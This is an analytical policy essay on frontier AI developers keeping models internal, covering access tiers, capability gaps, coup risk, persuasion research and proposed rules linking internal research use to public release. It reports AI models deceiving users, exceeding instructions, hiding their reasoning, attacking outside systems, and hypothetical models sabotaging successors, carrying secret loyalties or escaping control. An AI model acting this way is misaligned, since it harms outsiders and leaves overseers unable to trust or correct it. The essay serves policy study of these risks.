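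The proposal's mathematics doesn't determine how strict access should be. It defines the widest permissible access as the point where expected harm reaches a limit set by the regulator. But the proposal doesn't estimate that harm, give a number for the limit or test the tiers on real users, and its curves are only illustrations. It also assumes that wider access always weakens control, and leaves out the harm that defenders could prevent with the model. The formula counts a hospital only as one more user, even if the hospital reduces the total risk by using the model to find its own weak login before a criminal does.

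According to the proposal itself, restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and a broad Tier 2 would manage this problem but not eliminate it. Its recommendation that independent bodies set the criteria is useful even if no one adopts the tiers. A regulator could test it cheaply by having such a body review a few hundred applications that a developer has already decided. If the body approved many of the small hospitals and foreign laboratories that the developer had rejected, and later monitoring found no more misuse among them than among other users, the developer's vetting would have been stricter than safety required.

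## Models that stay inside the company

Vetted access lets at least some outsiders use a restricted model, but nobody outside the developer can use an internal-only one. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal-only model, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, running AI agents and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell.

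Anthropic's own account suggests that its lead over the models it sold was modest. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. This difficulty also leaves outsiders with very little evidence of how large the lead is.

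### What the companies confirmed in the autumn

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The newspaper didn't say which ones, so outsiders can't judge how serious the decline was.

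OpenAI had built the model to handle complex tasks with less supervision, which makes both faults more dangerous. Suppose the hospital's technician used it to check one login page. A model that exceeds its instructions might also change settings on the patient records system, and a model that misreports its work might omit that change from its report. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to withhold the model even if no criminal ever used it.

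Customers lost fairly little. The payment company, for example, missed one upgrade. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI expected to release other new models soon. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff went on using GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI may have gained no advantage from keeping it.

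Two months later, Axios described a much larger gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

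The companies did not confirm the size of the gap. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they may not be typical of the companies' thousands of employees, since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter.

Some evidence of what unreleased models can do is public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results make it plausible that unreleased models are far better than released ones at mathematics, but they provide little evidence about whether the same models would be much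 better at writing payment software.

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay about slowing down AI development, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It disclosed three separate decisions, which some headlines ran together:

- Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, in words that Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes from the essay.
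- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long early stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

Pausing a release widens the gap between the models available to the company's staff and to the public for as long as staff keep using the unreleased model, while limiting internal use narrows it. Delaying pretraining makes Anthropic's staff wait for the next model along with everyone else, so the company gives up part of its lead over rivals without moving further ahead of its customers. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months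 apart.

The pause on releases is the hardest of the three to assess. Amodei wrote in the announcement that the pause had delayed "some model launches", but he did not say there which ones or by how much. Scripps News points out that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, so the public was not limited to June's Fable 5.

### Measuring the gap

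The simplest way to measure the gap between internal and public models is to count days. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview 105 days before the company released Fable 5. A delay of that length matters more when models are improving quickly, so it helps to express the delay as a difference in capability too.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, and the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. In 105 days, the frontier would therefore move by

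15 × 105/365 ≈ 4.3 points.

If progress doubled to 30 points a year, the same delay would equal 8.6 points. If progress kept accelerating, a company could therefore keep its delay constant and still leave the public further behind with each release.

Treating 4.3 points as the actual gap means assuming that the index rises steadily, that Fable 5 was about as capable as the model staff had used in February, and that Anthropic's staff had nothing stronger by June. Customers may have received something better than the original Mythos Preview, since Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5 as new. Staff may also have had a stronger model by June, because the company's August risk report, which covered the period only up to 15 July, already described Model 2.

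The steady trend also leaves out sudden jumps. If the best public model scores 150 and a developer finishes one that scores 158, the gap is 8 points before any delay begins. Something like this probably happened with Mythos Preview, since thezvi judged its improvement over Opus 4.6 to be worth several ordinary releases. For those 105 days, 4.3 points is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

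The gap also differs between users. The payment company can buy from any developer, so GPT-5.5 narrowed its gap before Fable 5 arrived. A biologist may have gained little even in June, because Fable 5's filters send many of her questions to a weaker model.

Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, so its advantage ends when a public model catches up. If Model 2 were 3 points ahead on Epoch's index, public models improving at the usual rate would match it in about ten weeks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview refers to the company's own internal version of the index, so Anthropic could make this estimate much less speculative. Publishing an internal model's score, or even a range, would show outsiders the size of the gap without helping anyone misuse the model.

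If companies pause releases but not research, the gap between internal and public models keeps growing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in September Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. At 15 points a year, each month of paused releases would add about 1.25 points to the gap.

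### Why a company might use a model instead of selling it

Big Technology argues that whether a company profits from keeping its best model in-house depends on how much competition it faces. If one or two companies are far ahead, they do best by selling access to their models at a high markup. If several are almost level, competition drives down the price of access, and most of the profit comes from products built on the models. Big Technology places OpenAI and Anthropic between these two situations, where withholding the best model may be profitable.

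Anthropic and OpenAI already sell products as well as access to their models. Anthropic has Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI has put its coding tool, Codex, into ChatGPT. A software firm that buys access to Claude may therefore be paying a future competitor.

But a company that withholds a model loses sales. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month in profit from its best model. If it sold only the previous model, some customers would leave for a rival and its profit would fall to $600 million a month. Withholding the best model for three months would therefore cost $1.2 billion, and the products the company builds in that time would have to earn more than that in extra profit to make withholding worthwhile.

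Those products could keep earning money after rivals catch up, since a business that has moved its accounts to a new system rarely moves them again soon. But customers who left for a rival's model might not come back either. According to Big Technology, ending sales of the best models would probably "demolish" revenue from access, which would be a serious problem for a company that wants to sell shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Scripps News put the company's value at about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Investors who pay that much expect sales to grow quickly.

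Altman rejected the idea in a July interview, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." That promise doesn't bind OpenAI, but the company's behaviour gives it some support. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September, when it could have kept the model for its own products.

A short head start is more plausible than permanent hoarding because it costs much less. In the example, withholding the model for one month would cost $400 million, and the company could do this with every new model. A chip shortage would reduce the cost further, because a company that already can't serve all its customers loses fewer sales by withholding a model and can use the chips for its own work.

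The safety debate could lead companies to almost the same strategy that Big Technology describes, but for a different reason. Mills reports that some people see a solution in companies keeping their strongest models internal and giving outsiders products built with them, for example in business, science and mathematics. If a company did this, outsiders couldn't tell from the products alone whether it was protecting the public or its profits.

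Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* had already argued in June that Fable 5's safeguards reflected Anthropic's intention to protect or entrench its lead. One of the filters screens requests for help with building cutting-edge AI, which handicaps competitors whatever its purpose. A commercial motive fits less well with Anthropic's decision to sell Fable 5 to everyone, since the payment company could then use it to write competing software.

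Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement of 30 November. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but they were reacting to a long essay after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise can't show that they expected to profit from withheld models, so it doesn't settle the question of motive either.

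Keeping a model internal changes which firms fall behind. Under Project Glasswing, the bank had a tool that the payment company lacked. If Anthropic gives the model to neither, neither firm has that advantage over the other, but both are behind Anthropic. That may be fairer between the two firms, but it would hurt both if Anthropic started selling payment software. Developers have a plausible incentive to use a withheld model to take over their customers' market, but there is no documented case of one doing so and little evidence of actual harm.

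### From exclusive access to political power

The worst political outcome would be a coup carried out with AI. Forethought's three risk factors come from a 2025 analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They start from the fact that a coup normally needs many people.

Governments rely on soldiers, police and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this limits rulers. If rulers treat the population that supplies their security forces too badly, those forces may overthrow them or stand aside while others do. Members of the forces can also refuse particular orders, such as to shoot at protesters. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and police, both limits weaken.

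The danger then depends on whose orders the systems follow. A head of government could openly insist on systems that obey only him, or someone could secretly tamper with a model. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare a secretly loyal AI to a human spy. Such an AI might appear to put the law and the good of society first while advancing the interests of a small group.

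Tampering with an AI model is more dangerous than ordinary spying because an entire AI workforce can be copied from a few models. Someone who tampered with one model during training could end up with a copy loyal to them in every office that used it.

Plotters with exclusive access to the strongest model could use it to plan their next stage, break into other systems and hide the tampering, while the people trying to detect them had only weaker models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to take over AI systems that control a military, including backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyberattacks. A group that succeeded could then use AI surveillance to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

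*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains how the required lead could develop inside a company. The most valuable internal use of its models is AI research, which lets the leading company move further ahead. As its lead grows, it has less reason to sell its best systems and show competitors what they can do, so outsiders know less about them.

A legislature can't limit a capability it doesn't know exists, so the report treats undetected accumulation of power as a danger in its own right, even if no one at the company is planning a coup. In the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa make the related complaint that citizens can't see into the companies that make these decisions and have almost no influence over them.

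The argument has some weak points when applied to the companies of 2026. Human soldiers and officials still do most of the work of government, and they can refuse to do it. Rivals are usually only months behind, so a company might lose its lead before it could do much with it. More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models, which suggests that employees talk and that a large conspiracy inside a developer would be hard to keep secret. That protection would weaken if AI systems replaced most of the employees.

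Release also wouldn't remove every risk in the analysis. A secretly loyal model is most useful to plotters if governments and businesses everywhere rely on it, so keeping it inside the company would limit its reach, but wide release gives more outsiders a chance to notice its odd behaviour. Release most clearly helps by reducing exclusive access, because other people then have a comparable model for checking the company's work.

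Apollo's proposals aim to reduce the danger without giving everyone the model. A company would give staff access to its strongest systems based on what their work requires, possibly with security clearance. One internal body would supervise deployment decisions, and another would enforce the rules through monitoring and human review. Before employees began using a system, the company would describe its abilities and safeguards to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Existing law might help. Apollo examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public or commercial release.

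Limiting which staff have access to the models would make a plot by a few people harder, but it could also concentrate power further if the chief executive chose who had access. The oversight body therefore needs members whom the chief executive can't dismiss. Informing government agencies is a useful second check. Officials could misuse what they learn, so this check works best if a legislature or court can see the same information.

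### What the persuasion experiments show

A small group could also gain political influence by persuading people more effectively than its opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

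In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and asked for a new rating afterwards. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group had a neutral chat with ChatGPT instead.

The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

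| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

These are points on the scale of agreement, so a 4.6-point lead doesn't mean a party would win 4.6% more votes. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

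Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. Their experiments support part of that concern, because a campaign with AI would have an advantage in text conversations over one that relied only on human volunteers. But the models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all publicly available, so two rival parties could have bought access to the same ones.

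The experiments therefore compared AI with people, but did not compare an internal-only model with a public one. The result about speed gives some reason to expect a small difference, since public models already write far faster than any human. A stronger model might still choose better facts or understand the other person better. Embedded evaluators could test this by comparing an unreleased model with a public one on the same issues.

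Real campaigns also have to get people to join the conversation. The researchers had recruited the participants in their experiments to talk for several minutes, whereas a voter can ignore a message. A developer whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users would have less trouble reaching voters than a small party with a better model. In elections, control of a popular product may therefore matter more than a few months' lead in capability.

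### The dangers that remain inside

When Mills asked Anthropic about its unreleased models, a spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company was arguing that its responsibility begins during training, but the same point limits the safety benefits anyone can claim for withholding a model.

Withholding a model is most effective against misuse by outsiders. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* points out that users can jailbreak a public model's safeguards, which apparently happened to Fable 5 soon after its launch. Criminals can't jailbreak a model they can't access. If Anthropic's classifiers aren't yet good enough for its newer models, pausing the release of those models prevents some attacks until better classifiers can block them.

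Misalignment is different because a misaligned model can do harm wherever it runs. According to Mills, unreleased models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. Free Press Journal identifies them as two OpenAI models and adds that another accessed an Australian health system's database. Hugging Face and the health system suffered the consequences of models they could not have bought. Release dates don't capture this form of inequality, in which outsiders bear part of the risk while the developer gets all of the early benefit.

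A company may also give an internal model wider permissions than a customer would. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview considers the threat from a model that misuses its permissions inside an organisation. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning, which would make such misuse harder to detect.

Insiders can misuse a model too, especially if the company applies weaker safeguards to its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, which lasted eleven months and which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. During that time, the contractors' chats had weaker safeguards against bioweapons misuse than ordinary customers' chats did, though the number of chats isn't evidence that any contractor tried to build a weapon.

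Withholding a model doesn't prevent theft either, because it doesn't fix security flaws in the company's internal systems. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and created restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Delaying pretraining helps more directly, since there is nothing to steal until training begins, and Anthropic is using the time to improve its security.

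Outside evaluators can replace some of the scrutiny customers would have provided. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in people from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies have not given evaluators everything that phrase implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even a good evaluator may miss a fault that would appear quickly among millions of users, though those users might also be the first people harmed by it.

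OpenAI could have released a version of GPT-6.1 Astra that answered questions but couldn't act on other computer systems. That would have removed much of the danger of the model exceeding its instructions. But it wouldn't have made the model's reports more honest, and customers would have lost its ability to work independently, which was its main attraction. Since customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra, withholding its successor looks reasonable.

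Anthropic attributed its pause to inadequate misuse classifiers, which matter much less for customers whose identity and purpose it has already checked. If misuse by strangers is the paused models' only serious problem, the company could offer them to a wider range of vetted users, including small firms and hospitals. If the models are also likely to exceed their instructions or hide what they have done, vetting customers won't solve that problem, and Anthropic should restrict its own staff's use until it has fixed it.

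## Rules linking internal use of a model to its public release

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. Its lead over the public can then grow with each generation. Three proposals from 2026 would restrict this use of new models, and they differ mainly on whether the public must have access to a model before its developer can use it this way.

### What the three proposals ask for

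In the essay that announced Anthropic's delays on 30 November, Amodei also outlines a law for frontier developers based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the speed limit would set an initial period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt.

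Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait for itself. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research on upcoming models. Business Today reports that safety work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Neither the 14-day wait nor the proposed legal wait requires the company to release anything.

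Two days later, Patel proposed an amendment that would bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days. Developers could take as long as they needed to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse dangerous requests, including requests for help with frontier AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had also been released.

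*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from AI Futures Notes, recommends against delaying a model's release unless the developer also slows down development and internal use. A footnote goes further, saying that companies should ideally release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research. The post calls its main recommendation tentative, and it doesn't draft a rule or specify a number of days.

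In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies wait much longer, until about nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research. The public would probably have the model by then, a situation the proposal calls a "negative internal-public gap".

### One model under each rule

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model on day 0. It needs 60 days to build the safeguards for public release and releases the model as soon as they are ready. With the new model's help, its researchers could build a successor in 120 days. With only the previous model, they would work half as fast.

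| Rule | First use in AI research | Delay to the successor | First use in AI research if the developer never releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 | None | Day 0 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Day 14 | 7 days | Day 14 |
| Release first, as AI Futures Notes prefers for the strongest models | Day 60 | 30 days | Never |
| Amodei's wait, at 90 days | Day 90 | 45 days | Day 90 |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | Day 150 | 75 days | Never |

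The delay is shorter than the wait because the researchers keep working with the older model. If *w* is the wait and *s* is their speed with the older model as a fraction of their speed with the new one, then

delay = *w* × (1 − *s*),

as long as they don't finish the successor before the wait ends. At half speed, a 90-day wait costs 45 days. If the older model let them work at 90% of full speed, the same wait would cost only 9 days. A wait therefore costs little if AI contributes little to research and much more if AI does most of it. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its nine-month rule, and hopes it will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast.

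With no rule, the developer's AI researchers get the model 60 days before the public. Under Amodei's 90-day wait, the public gets it 30 days before the researchers do, and under Patel's rule, 90 days before. But these rules cover only research on new models. Staff could still use the model from day 0 for other work, such as writing payment software, and the public is 60 days behind on that work in every row of the table.

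The last column shows the main difference between Amodei and Patel. Under Amodei's law, a developer could keep every model secret and still, after 90 days, use each one to build the next. Patel would let a developer use a model in AI research only if it releases that model. AI research is probably the internal use that a leading company values most.

A waiting period also limits how many times a year AI can improve itself. If each model must be 90 days old before it helps build another, at most about four generations of models can be built this way in a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, but that limit would have little effect because training a model also takes time. In the hypothetical case, Patel's rule would allow at most two or three.

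A fixed wait limits the number of steps but not their size, so four large steps a year could still be very fast. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, who thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei's fifth principle is meant to address the size of the steps by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that the essay doesn't specify the thresholds.

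The phrase "much more capable" also leaves a gap in Amodei's proposal. A developer could train five models in a row, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none was a big enough step to trigger the wait. Anthropic described its unreleased Model 2 as only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, so it isn't clear that the law would have covered it. To prevent developers from avoiding the wait through a series of small steps, regulators could compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

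The harm done by any wait depends on what foreign rivals do in the meantime. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Losing 45 days on each of four model generations would add up to 180 days, enough to erase a 6-month lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. That is plausible for companies that mainly copy, but nobody knows how much of Chinese progress depends on copying.

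### Patel's main argument

Patel compares keeping a dangerous model for AI research to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby because it can't be trusted in the park. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A model that helps build its successor could sabotage it, for example by corrupting its training data or leaving weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it.
2. The successor will be more capable, so this could do more harm than anything the public might do with the present model.
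3. Before a developer can trust a model to build its successor, it has to solve every problem that it would have to solve for a public release, and others as well.
4. A developer that calls a model too dangerous for the public has left at least one of those problems unsolved.
5. The developer therefore shouldn't use the model to build its successor.

The third step is the weakest. If a model does exactly what its user wants and has no aims of its own, careful researchers could use it to write training code with little risk of sabotage, but a terrorist could use it to design a virus. The developer therefore needs good misuse filters before it can sell the model, though those filters do very little to make AI research safer.

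The number of users matters as well. Suppose 10 million people use a model, one in a million of them wants to kill many people, and each of those ten has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. If only 5,000 employees have the model and the same rates apply, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. The developer could therefore reasonably call the model, with the same safeguards, too dangerous for the public but safe enough for its staff.

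Patel answers that a monitor too weak to catch someone making a bioweapon can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model. He has a point, because both tasks involve noticing harm in a huge volume of text and code. But a developer can watch its own research much more closely than it can watch its customers. It can record every action, hold suspicious code for human review and stop all its agents for a day, while customers would not accept a service that worked this way.

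Patel's argument is much stronger when the model itself is untrustworthy. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it deceived users and went beyond its instructions. Those faults are at least as dangerous in a model that is writing its successor's training code, where a false report could hide a change for months, so OpenAI would have even better reason to keep the model away from AI research than from customers. Anthropic blamed its release pause on its misuse classifiers, so the argument applies less clearly to the models it is holding back.

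Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a company shouldn't let an unsafe model build its successor. Patel relies on the benefits of release to support the further claim that even a safe model must spend 90 days on the market first. He expects public use to help developers correct faults in alignment, alert citizens and governments to what AI can do, and keep one company from gaining too much power.

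He also expects companies to release less if no law requires them to release. Before a release, a company has to build filters and user interfaces, prepare its cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as making presentations. This work takes staff away from building the next model. Companies may also fear a political backlash if each release visibly replaces more workers, although Patel says the data do not yet show AI fully automating white-collar jobs.

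### How a release rule could go wrong

Under Patel's rule, each extra day spent on safeguards delays the model's use in AI research by a day. A company in a close race would be tempted to declare its safeguards ready too early. Someone outside the company would have to confirm that the safeguards worked, so the rule depends on the quality of that inspection.

A company could also comply in name only by setting a price that almost nobody can pay, offering too little computing power, or installing filters so strict that the model is useless for ordinary work. The law would therefore need to define release by what customers actually get. For example, it could require the public version to perform nearly as well as the internal one on programming and office tasks, while allowing it to be much weaker at hacking and biology.

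Patel would let the public version refuse frontier AI research so that foreign rivals cannot use it to speed up their own work. But universities and small AI companies would also be barred from using it for this research indefinitely, while the developer could use the full model for it after 90 days. The payment company would get a better programming tool under this rule, but a startup that wanted to compete with Anthropic would still lack the help with AI research that it needed most.

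The rule would also have given the government more power in June. Suppose Anthropic had finished training Mythos Preview on 24 February, when staff first used it, and that Fable 5 counted as its public version. Amodei's 90-day wait would have ended on 25 May, and Patel's on 7 September, 90 days after Fable 5 came out. If the days when the Commerce Department's order kept Fable 5 offline had not counted, Patel's date would have moved to about 25 September. An official who suspended a product would also have delayed the company's research. The law could count days under a government suspension toward the wait unless officials showed that the model was also unsafe to use inside the company.

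Sometimes the risk of misuse is the only obstacle to release, and better filters could take a year. Congress could then let the developer count a period of broad access for vetted users in place of public release, provided that independent evaluators agreed that the model was otherwise safe. AI Futures Notes argues that a limited release loses most of the benefits, citing Project Glasswing. A programme that admitted thousands of small firms, hospitals and foreign laboratories would preserve more of those benefits, though citizens would still learn less about the model than if they could try it themselves.

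### Where a dangerous model does its damage

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) takes the opposite view from Patel and would slow releases while letting development continue. It compares AI to medicine, where laboratories constantly develop new compounds but must show that a drug is safe before pharmacies can sell it. The comparison works well for misuse by customers but badly for a model that helps with AI research, because an untested drug doesn't help design the next one while it waits for approval.

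AI Futures Notes bases its argument on this difference. It addresses the risk of an AI takeover, either by a misaligned system or on behalf of a small group of people. A company uses one model to develop a better one, releases the better one, and repeats. The takeover might follow a release, but the released model's aims would come from the earlier model that built it inside the company.

An inspection just before release could come too late. A model capable of taking over might behave well during tests, escape, or persuade people to release it. It might also be so useful that companies and governments felt unable to hold it back. A long gap between internal use and public release makes this worse because society learns what AI can do only after losing the chance to respond. Outside safety researchers also have to work without the best models.

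The post concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It describes the effect over roughly one to five years as unclear, because release lets more defenders prepare and shows people which dangers are real. It argues that delay is likely to be harmful in the long run, but says the case is not conclusive. It adds that attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, although refusals in biology do less harm to defenders.

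It also concedes that the best way to limit misuse might be to deliberately keep the gap wide, so that defenders always have much better models than attackers. This would be expensive and require great discipline. If a much stronger model then reached the public all at once, people would be less prepared than if they had seen steady improvement.

The most important concession may be that other developers can use a released model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which the post calls plausibly the biggest downside of release. This would speed up the whole industry, which works against the purpose of a waiting period. The post still tentatively concludes that release does more good than harm, and suggests blocking requests for frontier AI research to limit the damage. Blocking them would bring back the unfairness to small AI companies.

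According to the post, Mythos Preview posed little risk of a global catastrophe, and Anthropic should have released it soon after training. The post may be right about that risk, but a wave of attacks on hospitals could kill people while falling far short of a global catastrophe, and fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found had patches when it announced the model. The case for an early release in April was therefore weaker than the post suggests.

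The post's advice fits Anthropic's position in November better. The company's release pause had no end date, while its new rule kept a model out of AI research for only 14 days, and together these widen the gap. But the company was also delaying pretraining, which slowed development as the post recommends. If pretraining starts in January while the release pause continues, the advice would count against the pause.

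### Laws that take effect at release

A post on AI Futures Notes raises the concern that existing laws widen the gap by attaching duties to release. According to the post, the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks to offer it in the EU. California's SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a transparency report before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has the same requirements.

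These duties widen the gap only if they take longer than the rest of the preparation for release. If the imaginary developer needs 20 days to write a report and 60 to build safeguards, it can do both at once and still release on day 60. SB 53 lets a developer publish the report on the day of release and doesn't require official approval. Anthropic already publishes system cards with its models, so the law probably delays its releases by days at most. The long delays of 2026 came from companies' own decisions and from the White House and Commerce Department.

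The post does not mention that SB 53 also covers internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human control. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the developer can use the model without waiting for a reply. So the public can learn more about a model on sale than about a stronger one that the company uses only internally. New York revised RAISE to resemble the Californian law, so the same is probably true there.

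The EU Act is less clear. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could rely on this exemption if it used a withheld model only for AI research, such as building the model's successor, but this would be harder if the model also ran a product sold in Europe.

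A law requiring official approval before release could widen the gap much more. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes an option in which CAISI, the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, would decide whether a model is safe to release. If the decision took another 60 days, the public in the example would wait until day 120, while the company's researchers used the model throughout. Requiring the same approval before the model's first use in AI research would remove the company's advantage.

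Amodei's first two principles follow this approach. Diario TI reports that developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, so they could no longer avoid inspection by keeping a model secret. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. This seems a better answer to AI Futures Notes than removing the duties on release, since customers need protection too.

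AI Futures Notes raises a similar objection to liability, which would make companies pay for the harm their models cause. It argues that liability could discourage release without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm to outsiders. But unreleased OpenAI models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, so internal use can harm outsiders directly. Liability would therefore cover at least some internal accidents, though a court case would come too late to stop a model from corrupting its successor.

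### Inspecting a model that the public can't use

Any rule on internal use is hard to enforce from outside. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's speed limit with the SALT treaties, which limited missiles that satellites could count. A data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. Enforcement therefore depends on people inside the company.

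An inspector has to decide what counts as AI research. If an engineer uses the new model to make the company's servers faster, customers benefit, but training the next model also becomes cheaper. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such cases by examining what the model does. It is more worried about separating safety research from capabilities research, because most projects contain some of both. Companies could therefore use Amodei's exemption for safety work to avoid the wait. The group mainly proposes requiring companies to publish most of the code and results from their safety research, so that a company that labeled capabilities research as safety work would have to share most of it with rivals.

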